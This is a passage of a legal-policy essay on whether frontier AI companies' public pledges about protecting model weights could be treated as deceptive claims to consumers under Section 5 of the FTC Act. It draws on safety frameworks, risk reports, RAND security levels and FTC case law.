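# Whether frontier AI companies' security pledges count as statements to consumers under US deception law

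## Model weights, security pledges and the federal ban on deception

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other companies that build the most capable AI models make many public statements about how they guard those models against theft. These statements appear in safety policies, joint pledges with competitors, testimony to Congress, submissions to government agencies and documents for investors. Some describe what a company does now, while others, known as security pledges, promise what it will do later.

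US federal law bans deception in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to their choices. But companies write few of their security pledges for consumers, so it is unclear how far the ban applies to these pledges.

### What a developer guards, and who can check

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's weights as "the learned parameters of trained models". Training adjusts these billions of numbers until the model's predictions are good. By the end, they hold nearly everything the model can do. The weights are stored as computer files. Unlike engineers' know-how, they can be kept on a few secured servers, but anyone who copies the files can run the model.

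Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs the model's architecture (its structure before training begins), which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

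A developer also loses control of a model once it is stolen. While the model runs only on the developer's machines, the developer can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can do none of this with a stolen copy, and it cannot take the copy back. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. Companies have always had a commercial motive to prevent such leaks. RAND also cited the security of the wider public, because future models may be dangerous enough to matter to national security.

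Weight theft differs from distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers and trains a different model on them. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the NSA, CISA and the FBI said China-based companies were distilling American models. Distillation doesn't require access to the weights, so a developer could lose a great deal to it and still have kept every promise it made about guarding its weights.

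Outsiders have almost no way to find out how well a developer guards its model weights. A buyer can test a chatbot's answers and compare its price with a competitor's, but cannot learn from using it who inside the company can copy the weights, or whether an intruder already has. The developer cannot simply publish the details either. RAND accepted that companies hold security information that they cannot "effectively or responsibly communicate externally". It also recognized that, because of this secrecy, one security team's idiosyncratic view can have consequences far beyond the company.

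A dispute in December 2026 showed how little outside evidence there is of weight security. RAND had interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, and drawn up a five-level scale for weight security, with each level matched to a class of attacker. Mehta (2026), summarising a Financial Times report in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, wrote that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. Safeguards at that level may stop criminals but could fail against government hackers. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

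That objection may well be fair, but if so, even the specialists who designed the scale were judging the companies from outside. The firmest evidence in the affair came from Anthropic. In a risk report that August, as Faisal recounts, the company had placed two kinds of attacker outside the scope of its safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and state hackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer met that bar. Customers, journalists and most officials therefore know roughly what developers choose to tell them, so it matters a good deal whether any law punishes a developer for telling them something false.

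### The text of Section 5

The most obvious law to consider is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. It declares unlawful "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce." Congress did not define "unfair" or "deceptive" in that sentence, or specify who the victim must be. The next paragraph directs the FTC to prevent persons, partnerships and corporations from using such practices, but exempts a list of businesses that includes banks, airlines and common carriers and does not include AI developers.

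To issue a complaint under Section 5, the FTC must have reason to believe that a company has broken the law and conclude that a proceeding would serve the public interest. The company then gets a hearing, and if the Commission finds a violation, it orders the company to stop. The company may ask a federal court of appeals to set the order aside, but the court must accept the Commission's findings of fact if evidence supports them. Under this procedure, a company faces fines only if it violates a final order. The U.S. Code sets the fines at up to $10,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, and each day that a company continues to disobey the order counts as a separate offence.

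Readers who come from AI policy may confuse the public-interest condition with the test for deception. A theft of weights might endanger many people, which would give the FTC an excellent reason to take up a case, but the danger would not make the developer's statement deceptive. To decide whether it is deceptive, the FTC has to consider how the statement affects consumers.

### The three elements of deception

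Congress did not define "deceptive," so the FTC and the courts worked out its meaning case by case over several decades. Over the dissent of two commissioners, the FTC (1983) gathered the results into its *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter to the chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The letter states enforcement policy and is not a statute, but lawyers still begin with its three elements.

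First, there must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. A representation is a claim, either express or implied. The words of an express claim determine its meaning. For an implied claim, the FTC examines the whole document and the nature of the transaction, and it sometimes needs outside evidence of how people understood the claim, such as a survey. An omission can mislead by turning what the company did say into a half-truth. A claim can also mislead because the company lacks support for it. The FTC explained that most advertisements that make objective claims imply that the company has specific grounds for them, so consumers who believe this are misled if those grounds don't exist. The FTC's examples of deceptive practices also include failure to perform promised services, which matters for security pledges because a pledge is a promise about future conduct.

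Second, the FTC takes the viewpoint of a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances, adjusting for claims aimed at a particular group. It judges a claim by its net impression, the overall message such a person takes away, regardless of the literal wording. A company is not liable for every foolish reading. The FTC repeated an old example that a baker has no duty to correct people who believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. It also generally does not pursue puffery, meaning boasts that ordinary buyers do not take seriously. But if a claim has two reasonable meanings and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

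The third element is materiality. A claim is material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice of a product or conduct toward it. The FTC presumes that some kinds of claims, including express ones, are material. For other claims, it may have to provide evidence. It does not have to prove injury separately, because it considers injury and materiality "different names for the same concept". In its view, a consumer who would have chosen differently without the deception has already suffered the harm the law addresses.

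Suppose a photo-storage service tells customers on its sign-up page that it encrypts every picture and that its staff cannot open them, but the pictures are stored unencrypted on a server and forty employees have the password. The claim is express and false, so it is likely to mislead. A reasonable person would believe it, since it doesn't sound like a boast. Privacy is also one of the reasons people choose one storage service over another. The FTC therefore has a case even if no employee ever looks at a picture.

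If the service instead says it will delete a customer's pictures within thirty days after the customer leaves, but keeps them for years, it has failed to perform a service that it promised.

### What the FTC need not prove

The FTC has to prove less than a private plaintiff suing for fraud. The plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false, or did not care whether it was, and that the plaintiff believed it and acted on it.

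The FTC does not have to show that the claim deceived anyone, so it can act before anyone is deceived. The question, in its words, is whether a practice is "likely to mislead, rather than whether it causes actual deceptions". Courts had accepted this standard long before 1983. Preston and Richards (1986), in *Consumer Miscomprehension as a Challenge to FTC Prosecutions of Deceptive Advertising*, cite appeals court decisions from 1944, 1960 and 1963, and explain that Congress meant the FTC's power to prevent deception more than to punish it.

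The claim also need not be likely to mislead most people. In 1972 the FTC prosecuted Firestone, which had advertised its tires as "safe under all conditions of use". In a survey Firestone produced, 85 percent of respondents did not think the advertising made the claims the FTC alleged. The court of appeals still upheld the finding against the company, remarking that such a finding would be hard to overturn if the advertisement misled 15 percent of the buying public, or even 10 percent. Under the 1983 statement, a practice is deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers".

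The advertising industry disliked this and paid for research on it. By Preston and Richards's account, Jacob Jacoby and colleagues showed short television messages to 2,700 people in shopping malls, then asked them whether statements about the content were true or false. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. The industry implied that people misunderstand everything at about that rate, so the FTC should blame an advertiser only for confusion above it. Preston and Richards replied in part by citing past cases, where the percentages behind findings of deception had typically risen since the early cases, reaching 62 to 65 percent in one against Sun Oil.

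The industry had a point, and it applies more strongly to a technical security document than to a tire advertisement, since many people would misread such a document through no fault of the company that wrote it. The requirement that a reading be reasonable solves some of this problem, but it does not settle whose readings to count. Firestone's percentages were easy to interpret because the relevant population was people who might buy tires. It is much less obvious whom to survey about a policy paper on server security.

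Intent is also not one of the three elements, so a company that sincerely believes a false claim can still violate Section 5. Its state of mind matters mainly as evidence. If the company meant to convey a certain message, the FTC presumes that it was reasonable for consumers to take that message from the claim, and infers that the message was material. Opinions are a partial exception, because an opinion can be deceptive because the speaker does not honestly hold it.

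The FTC also does not have to prove individual reliance, so it needs no witness who read the claim, believed it and bought the product because of it. Reliance still matters indirectly, through the second and third elements. The FTC must judge the claim from the viewpoint of a reasonable consumer, and the claim must be likely to affect a consumer's choice. In effect, the agency considers whether a class of consumers would plausibly rely on the claim. If nobody in that class would see a statement or care about it, the statement does not meet the test for deception, even if a senator or a regulator relied on it heavily.

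The federal ban covers unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. Deception concerns what a company leads people to believe, while unfairness concerns harm. Under *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the FTC may call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. A company can therefore act unfairly without misleading anyone. The FTC gave the example of home insulation, whose sellers it required to disclose a standard rating because buyers otherwise had no common measure for choosing between products.

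### Why weights are a harder case than customer data

In the photo-storage example, the same person stores pictures with the company, receives its promise, chooses the service, and suffers if the promise is false.

Model weights belong to the developer, so a promise to guard them is primarily a promise to protect the developer's own property. If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights, a subscriber's chatbot will work as before, and the thief need not have taken any of the subscriber's data. The danger is to the public at large, including many people who have never bought anything from the developer and could not have protected themselves by buying from a competitor.

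## What safety frameworks say about protecting weights, and what the words claim

A developer usually explains how it protects its model weights in a safety framework, its published policy on managing severe risks from its models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, and noted that most such risk management remains voluntary. In a framework, a developer may write that it has put a control in place, that it will do so before releasing a dangerous model, that it hopes to do so eventually, or that the whole industry should. Deception law treats each of these statements differently.

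Anthropic and OpenAI use all four forms. Anthropic's statements appear in three documents. The main one is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July 2026. A separate roadmap, last updated on 19 October 2026, lists safety goals with target dates. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, and in the February 2026 report it described its controls for protecting weights one by one. It calls its stronger tier of protection ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). That February, the tier covered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 but not the smaller Haiku 4.5.

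OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets out the company's own approach to severe risks. In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designed to meet the requirements of AI laws in California and the European Union.

### The current wording

| Kind of statement | Source | Wording | Attacker it is meant to stop | Exclusion or right to amend |
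|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present fact | Anthropic, risk report, February 2026 | A program "to protect ASL-3 model weights against most non-state attackers" | Criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies | Excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel methods |
| Present fact | OpenAI, governance framework, May 2026 | "Model weights are protected through encryption (at rest and in transit)" | None named in the passage | Appears under a heading about unreleased weights; OpenAI will update the framework |
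| Conditional promise | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | No deployment of High-capability models until risks "are sufficiently minimized" | None named in the promise | OpenAI judges what is sufficient |
| Conditional promise | Anthropic, scaling policy, July 2026 | "we will maintain equally or more robust measures over time" | Those covered by ASL-3 | "Specifics may change"; no guarantee against adaptive attackers |
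| General aim | Anthropic, roadmap, October 2026 | To achieve "a strong majority" of listed security improvements by July 2027 | Anyone trying to compromise weights or training | "subject to change" |
| Recommendation to the industry | Anthropic, scaling policy, July 2026 | "security roughly in line with RAND SL4" | Well-resourced attackers, in some cases top-tier states | Anthropic does not commit to meeting it alone |

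SL4, in the last row, is the fourth of the five levels on RAND's scale. In the December 2026 dispute, outside assessors said neither company had exceeded SL3.

Anthropic names the attackers it cannot stop, which gives its critics something to quote but is legally safer than leaving the attackers unspecified. If a developer says only that it protects its weights, a reasonable reader might well assume this includes protection against foreign intelligence services, since those are the thieves people in this field talk about most. The FTC could then treat that protection as an implied claim. OpenAI's sentence about encryption carries this risk, which Anthropic's wording largely avoids, but the risk is mild because the sentence mostly describes methods.

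### Present facts and the evidence behind them

A statement that a control exists is the easiest kind for the FTC to test. Anthropic listed ten such controls in February. It said that a second employee must approve requests for access to weights, and that staff devices run only pre-approved software. It also said that privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, and that limits on outgoing traffic slow down anyone trying to copy files of several terabytes. These are express claims, so the FTC needs no survey to establish what they mean and can check them against the company's records. If engineers could copy the weights without a second employee's approval, the first claim would be false.

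Claims about results are harder cases. After describing its layered controls, OpenAI writes that its approach "ensures" that it can advance AI while keeping its critical assets, which include model weights, confidential and intact. Taken literally, this guarantees that nobody will steal the weights. A security engineer wouldn't read it that way, because engineers don't believe in such guarantees, but a less expert reader might. "Ensures" is probably the riskiest word in either company's account of its weight security, and OpenAI would lose little by deleting it.

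The FTC can also challenge a factual claim as unsupported without proving it false. The developer needs a reasonable basis when it makes the claim, and evidence gathered later does not make up for not having one. A developer that announced strong protection without testing it would be open to challenge even if no one ever tried to steal the weights. How much evidence is enough depends on the claim, the harm if it turns out false, the cost of checking it, and what specialists in the field would consider adequate. For weights, the possible harm is large and specialists' standards are high.

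A company that cites evidence for a claim must have at least the evidence it cites. OpenAI writes that "independent assessments validate effectiveness" and that SOC 2 Type II evaluations support its program. In these evaluations, an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Having audit reports is not enough to support a claim about protecting weights, because the audits must also cover the servers that hold them. If the auditors had examined only the systems that hold customer data, OpenAI's statement would mislead readers who took it to mean that the audits covered those servers.

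Both companies also refer to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. OpenAI calls its program "aligned with" the standard, while Anthropic says it has "attempted to broadly align" with it. A company can align with a standard without being certified by an auditor. Specialists know this, but many other people would assume the company is certified. If a developer had no certificate, the literal truth of "aligned" would not be a complete defence, because the FTC judges the net impression a statement gives.

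The FTC has said it will look closely before bringing a case about cheap, frequently bought goods that consumers can easily judge for themselves. A seller who lies about such goods loses repeat purchases, which deters some deception. The risk of losing subscribers does almost nothing to deter false claims about the security of model weights, because subscribers cannot see how well the developer protects them.

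A true statement can also become false without anyone at the company noticing. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include automatic filters that block requests for help with biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, reports that these filters were off for all traffic from the outside contractors who rate the models' answers from May 2025 until April 2026. In that time, about 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the log that would have recorded what they missed. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

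That lapse did not involve weight theft, but a rule requiring two people to approve access could also fail without anyone noticing. Since intent is not an element of deception, a developer that kept describing the rule in good faith would still be making a false claim. If it had not checked the control for a year, it would also have trouble showing a reasonable basis for the claim.

### Promises that depend on a threshold

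A company that makes a promise implies that it currently intends to keep it. If a developer's executives had already decided to release the next model whatever the tests showed, their promise to hold it back would be deceptive on the day they published it. The legal theory is simple, but proving the executives' intent would take internal messages or a witness.

A promise that a company made sincerely and later broke is harder to treat as deceptive. When the FTC counted unperformed services as deceptive, it referred to services promised under a warranty or contract, and a safety framework is usually neither. The photo-storage company owed its customers the deletion it promised them, but an AI developer's subscribers have not bought any particular level of server security. The FTC would have a better argument if it relied on the framework still being online. A developer that leaves its framework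 on its website is telling readers that this is its current policy. If it has already dropped the policy, that statement is false, and the FTC no longer has to treat the case as one about a failed service.

To prove a breach, though, the FTC has to know what would count as one. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with High capabilities, its term for the lower of two danger thresholds, until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached the threshold and how much minimizing is sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee. An outsider who argues that the safeguards were poor therefore shows only that they disagree with OpenAI's judgment.

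The FTC's treatment of opinions is the closest fit here. The FTC can pursue a company for stating an opinion it does not honestly hold or for misrepresenting the basis of an opinion. Suppose the Safety Advisory Group wrote in a memo that the protection of a new model's weights was inadequate, but OpenAI's leadership released the model anyway and announced that it had sufficiently minimized the risk. The FTC would have real evidence that OpenAI did not believe its announcement if the memo surfaced, but very little evidence otherwise.

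OpenAI's promise about its upper threshold, Critical, had even less content. OpenAI promised to require safeguards while a model at that level was still in development, but a critic pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not yet specified what those safeguards would be. In August 2026, OpenAI said that an upcoming system, Astra, may have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that the company was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). None of this is deceptive in itself, but anyone reassured by the April 2025 promise was relying on safeguards that OpenAI had not yet described.

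Anthropic used to make a promise with a stricter trigger. Its May 2025 policy required it to show that a new model was sufficiently below the danger threshold. If it couldn't, it would treat the model as dangerous, upgrade to the ASL-3 safeguards, and then assess whether the weights were highly protected against non-state attackers. Anthropic therefore had to increase security when it was in doubt about a model, and a company that released a model without showing what the policy required would plainly have broken its promise.

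Anthropic now promises to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Readers can compare its later protections with the ten controls from February. Anthropic would break the promise if it abolished the second approval and put nothing in its place. If it replaced the approval with another control, the dispute would be over whether the new one was equally robust, and Anthropic would have most of the evidence. Even so, this promise is firmer than one to do whatever is sufficient.

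Not every broken promise would interest the FTC. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed several cases in which it had not met the full letter of its own policy, including one in which it finished a round of safety tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026). The delay was a breach, but it is very hard to imagine anyone choosing a different chatbot because of it, so the promise about the date would not be material.

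### Boasts, aims and advice to others

A developer's lawyers would probably first argue that phrases such as "highly protected" and "tightly managed" are puffery. The phrases do sound like puffery, but the FTC decides the matter from context. It once rejected the defence for a television antenna that the seller had called an "electronic miracle". Nobody would take that phrase literally, but the advertisement made other grossly exaggerated claims, and the Commission concluded that the phrase would lead people to give more credence to the overall suggestion that this antenna was better than others.

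By the same reasoning, technical detail can turn a vague phrase into a factual claim. A chief executive's remark at a conference that the company takes security incredibly seriously is puffery, and the FTC would leave it alone. But Anthropic follows the phrase "highly protected" with a list of the attackers it aims to stop and the controls it uses against them, so readers have good reason to believe the phrase means something definite. A developer that takes credit for such detail can't then argue that readers shouldn't have taken the phrase seriously.

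A company claims less when it states an aim than when it makes a promise. By publishing its goal for July 2027, Anthropic tells readers that it has a list of security improvements, that people are working on them, and that it thinks a strong majority are within reach. The goal would be deceptive if there were no list or nobody had been assigned to it, but not if Anthropic tried and fell short. In its scaling policy, Anthropic explicitly describes its roadmap goals as public goals and "not hard commitments".

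Anthropic also discloses missed goals. It moved the deadline for a research project on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September 2026, saying it had prioritized more ordinary improvements. In October it reported that it had broadly achieved the substance of the goal but had not put matching effort into physical security. Such a record makes it much harder to argue that the original goal misled anyone who kept reading.

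The July 2027 goal is still odd. In the same paragraph, Anthropic observes that security depends on the strength of the weakest link, yet it aims to make only a strong majority of the security improvements. That may be realistic, but a customer shouldn't infer from it that the weights will be safe in July 2027, because a thief could exploit a weakness the company hasn't fixed.

A company's recommendations to the industry make no direct claim about the company itself, but their presentation can mislead readers. Anthropic's scaling policy has a table with the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for all developers in the next. For models that could help a well-funded team create a novel biological weapon, it recommends security roughly at RAND's fourth level (SL4). Anthropic's own plan for the same models is protection at least as strong as ASL-3, a tier whose scope excludes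 state attackers. A hurried reader could easily see "SL4" in a document with Anthropic's name on the cover and conclude that Anthropic has reached that level or promised to.

The FTC would read the table together with the rest of the document, which helps Anthropic. In the introduction, the company explains why it separated the columns and writes that it "cannot commit to following [the recommendations] unilaterally". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company's earlier policy went further and committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

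Whether or not that argument is right, Anthropic changed the text openly, which is what matters for deception law. A salesperson who told a client that the company's policy calls for SL4 would have a much weaker defense, because they would have left out the one sentence that makes the claim accurate.

### Disclaimers and the right to amend

Developers qualify nearly everything they write about weights, but a qualification prevents deception only if readers are likely to notice and understand it. The FTC warned in 1983 that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because many people read only the headline. It said fine print and routine disclaimers may not help either. It also said that a seller who uses a deceptive claim to make first contact with a buyer may have broken the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying.

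In the appendices of its February report, around page 100 of 104, Anthropic says which attackers it can stop. Two paragraphs later, it says that sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers are out of scope because "defending against such actors requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Although these exclusions come late in the report, anyone who reads the claim is likely to see them too, so it's hard to call them fine print.

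The roadmap states the goal less carefully, repeating that Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" without listing the excluded attackers alongside. Its introduction says "policymakers and customers" should be aware of where safety practices are headed, so it would be hard for Anthropic to argue that it never had customers in mind. The word "most" is a problem because it describes the number of attackers and ignores their ability. Anthropic's February report excluded state programs that specifically target the company, and about ten other groups with state-level resources. These are a tiny fraction of the world's hackers, but they include those most able to steal a model.

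Anthropic adds a disclaimer in the roadmap that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", because attackers keep adapting. That is sensible, but it doesn't address the exclusions, which concern attackers the defences were never meant to stop. The roadmap alone is probably still too weak a basis for a deception case, since the word "most" at least signals that there are exceptions, and Anthropic has published them. A company that put the same phrase on a pricing page would be taking a bigger risk.

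In October 2024 Anthropic published what it called "non-binding descriptions" of its plans for ASL-3, including multi-party approval for access to weights. In the same text it said that many of the security measures were already in place, but did not specify which. The "non-binding" label protects the company if it later dropped a plan, but would not protect it if the claim about existing measures was false when published.

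Clauses that allow a developer to amend its framework have a similar limit. OpenAI calls its approach a "living document" in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, and Anthropic uses the same phrase for its own policy. Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so readers may get no advance notice. It issued four revisions between the rewrite of February 2026 and July. Readers of such a document know that its promises may change, so the company can use the clause to answer a complaint that it changed its mind, but not a complaint that it stopped following the current version while leaving it online.

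In May 2025, Anthropic significantly narrowed its standard for weight security by amending a footnote. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision. It reasoned that the biological threat it worried about involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the filters than from theft. It also reasoned that the few employees able to steal a model did not change the risk much.

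That may be right about biological weapons, but a corporate client worried about a bribed engineer would not consider the change minor. Still, Anthropic recorded the change publicly and gave its reasons, so the amendment alone deceived nobody. The company would have risked a deception claim if its sales staff had kept describing the old scope.

Anthropic's risk reports also leave the company room to change course, though less obviously. Anthropic undertakes either to keep its practices in line with what a report describes or to disclose noteworthy departures, generally in a later report. With up to six months between reports, the company could drop a control in March and disclose this in August without breaking the undertaking. A customer who reads the February list of controls in June therefore can't tell from it whether those controls are still in place.

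### One statement, three readers

According to the February statement, a security program supported by ten controls protects ASL-3 weights against most non-state attackers. Sophisticated insiders and the most capable state hackers are out of scope. If every control exists, what would different people believe after reading the statement?

A paying chatbot subscriber would probably never open the report. If she did, "ASL-3" would mean nothing to her, and she might think "security" covered her own conversations, which the statement doesn't discuss. That mistake would be hard to blame on Anthropic, because the appendix's heading refers to model weights. If she read both the claim and the exclusion, she would conclude, roughly correctly, that the company can stop criminals but perhaps not governments. If she saw only a summary saying that ASL-3 security protects the model from theft, she would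 believe something false. The FTC considers how familiar the public is with a product, and hardly anyone outside the field knows what ASL-3 leaves out.

A corporate security officer would read the claim much more closely. The FTC would expect this, because it judges a claim aimed at specialists by what they know, as it would a drug advertisement written for doctors. The officer knows what a state hacker with an undisclosed software flaw can do, and would not need the exclusion explained. But the officer might take "sophisticated" to describe skill, and so assume that Anthropic can stop an ordinary employee with a grudge. In a footnote, Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as people who have persistent access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The protection therefore doesn't cover an engineer of ordinary talent whose job allows them to request access.

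This is the most misleading feature of the statement, though the footnote is on the same page and a professional would be expected to read it. The list of controls makes the misunderstanding more likely because it includes approval by a second employee, which is obviously meant to stop a single insider. The officer could reasonably believe that this control does so, although Anthropic does not claim that its program as a whole will stop such a person.

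He would also notice that Anthropic had redacted some of what it wrote about that control. By August the redactions had grown. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company withheld caveats on six of the ten controls and did not identify which six. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since a list of weaknesses would help thieves. Readers know the description is incomplete because Anthropic discloses the redactions, but they can't tell whether a caveat is trivial. If the hidden text explained that the second approval did not apply to most of the people who handle the weights, the published sentence would be a half-truth, even with a note that some content was missing.

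For a policy analyst, the exclusions matter more than the controls, because in them a leading developer admits that it cannot stop a determined government. The August report's claim that no frontier developer meets the higher bar also matters, because it is a factual claim about Anthropic's competitors. It may well be true, and the outside assessments of December 2026 are consistent with it for OpenAI. But Anthropic needed a reasonable basis for the claim in August, and it is not obvious how it would know how well all its competitors guard their servers, since they don't publish their weaknesses either.

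## Whose deception the FTC Act protects against

The same document could mislead a subscriber, a corporate security officer and a policy analyst. The FTC can act on the subscriber's or the security officer's mistake, but it can do very little about the analyst's unless the analyst is also a customer.

### How consumers came into the test

Section 5 bans deceptive practices "in or affecting commerce" without using the word "consumer". Read literally, the ban might cover a practice that deceived a senator or a journalist, if it affected commerce. Congress used the word only when it limited the FTC's power over unfair practices to those that injure consumers.

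*Federal Trade Commission v. IFC Credit Corp* (Cole, 2008), a ruling by a federal magistrate judge in Illinois, traces the FTC Act's history. The original Act of 1914 banned only unfair methods of competition, so it mainly protected honest firms from dishonest rivals. In 1938 Congress added the ban on unfair or deceptive acts or practices to protect consumers as well as competitors. Congress extended the ban to practices "affecting" commerce in 1975 and limited which practices count as unfair in 1994, but it never defined "consumer".

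The focus on consumers in deception law comes largely from the FTC's 1983 policy statement, which defines all three elements of deception in terms of a consumer. Courts apply much the same test. Cole took his version from appeals court decisions, which also require that the company made the claim to induce people to buy something. A future Commission could withdraw the 1983 statement, but those decisions would remain.

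Individual subscribers are clearly consumers. They decide whether to pay for a chatbot, which one to choose and what to tell it, and a false claim could affect any of these decisions. People who use a free version probably count too, because the FTC's test covers conduct regarding a product as well as the decision to buy it. The FTC's example of such conduct is a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for installing an oil filter. A subscriber might not care whether anyone steals the model's weights, but that affects whether a security claim is material, not whether the subscriber is a consumer.

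### Business customers

Many of a developer's customers are companies that buy chatbot accounts for their staff or use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the model. A company choosing a model to build its product on has more reason than a subscriber to read what the developer says about security, and it may be stuck with its choice for longer.

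Cole's case decided whether such customers count as consumers. NorVergence, a New Jersey company, sold phone and internet service to small businesses, religious organisations and other non-profits. Its salespeople promised large savings from a device called the Matrix, which customers had to lease. The device was an ordinary line splitter that cost NorVergence at most $1,300, but leasing it could cost up to $120,000 over five years. NorVergence sold about 800 of the leases to a finance company, IFC Credit, and then collapsed. IFC demanded that the customers keep paying, and the FTC sued IFC for deceptive and unfair practices.

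IFC argued that only a person buying for personal or household use is a consumer. The customers had signed leases stating that the equipment was not for personal, family or household purposes. Both sides agreed that no court had ruled on the point.

Cole rejected IFC's argument. He reasoned that Congress had defined "consumer" narrowly in other statutes and could easily have done so in this one. General dictionaries define a consumer as someone who buys or uses goods, without excluding businesses. The FTC had also treated small firms as consumers for decades, and Cole deferred to its view.

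This ruling helps the FTC, but it has weaknesses as a precedent. Cole was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, and FTC lawyers later settled it. His deference also rested partly on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024. Cole's arguments from the wording of the statutes don't depend on *Chevron*, though, and at least one later court has agreed with him. In a decision excerpted by the law firm Severson & Werson, the court cited Cole in rejecting a debt collector's plea that it pursued only commercial debts.

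A January 2026 appeals court decision carries more weight. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Corpay, Inc* (Rosenbaum, 2026), the Eleventh Circuit upheld a judgment that Corpay had deceived buyers of its fuel cards, which it designed for businesses that run vehicles. Corpay had advertised savings of five cents a gallon on one card, but customers saved an average of a tenth of a cent. Small and medium-sized businesses made up 90 to 95 percent of its customers, but the rest included FedEx, UPS and Coca-Cola. The trial court had applied the usual three elements, replacing the FTC's word "consumers" with "customers".

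The FTC has also brought a case about a security claim made to business buyers. Henry Schein Practice Solutions sold Dentrix G5, office software that dentists use to keep patient records. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Henry Schein Practice Solutions, Inc* (2016), the company advertised for two years that the software encrypted those records and helped dentists comply with federal medical privacy law. The database supplier had warned Schein before the launch that its protection method was weaker than standard encryption and that nobody had tested it publicly. In June 2013 a government security team called the method a "weak obfuscation algorithm", but Schein kept advertising encryption for another seven months.

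The FTC alleged that dentists who knew the truth might have bought different software or added protections of their own. It also alleged that, after a breach, dentists who believed the claims might wrongly have thought that the law excused them from telling patients, because it makes an exception for properly encrypted data. The FTC did not allege that anyone had stolen a record. Schein settled for $250,000 and agreed to notify every customer who had bought the software while the company was making the claims (FTC, 2016).

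The case shows that the FTC will treat a false security claim as deceptive even if every buyer is a professional practice and no theft has occurred. The settlement doesn't bind other companies, though, and Schein's claim described the product dentists were buying, so it was more closely tied to the customer's choice than a claim about model weights would be.

The FTC has taken the same view of AI customers. In January 2024 it published a blog post about companies that host models for others to use. According to Canter, a privacy lawyer, the FTC warned these companies in the post to keep their privacy commitments to users and customers, including businesses that connect through an API, no matter where they make them. The post isn't legally binding, and it concerned customers' data rather than model weights.

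### Claims aimed at a particular group

If a claim affects or mainly addresses a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. For example, the FTC thought terminally ill people might be especially susceptible to exaggerated promises of a cure, so a seller who targets them has to be more careful. A seller who addresses specialists can use more technical language without explaining it.

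The audience's expertise has to be relevant to the claim. Dentists are highly educated, but most of them know no more about encryption than their patients do. Many companies that build products on AI models also know little about security. A three-person firm that uses an API to summarise legal contracts is a business customer, but it may have no security staff. If a developer's sales page told such firms that its weights had "SL3 protection", the FTC would consider how a small software company would understand that phrase. A bank's security department would understand it differently, and probably more accurately.

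A developer can put the important exclusions in plain words next to the claim, where both kinds of customer will see them, even if it could reasonably complain that it cannot write one document for both.

The rule determines whose understanding counts once the FTC has identified a class of consumers. It does not make every audience consumers, so if a developer directs a statement at senators or investors, the FTC still has to connect the statement to someone's decision about a product.

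### Large companies and the N-Data dispute

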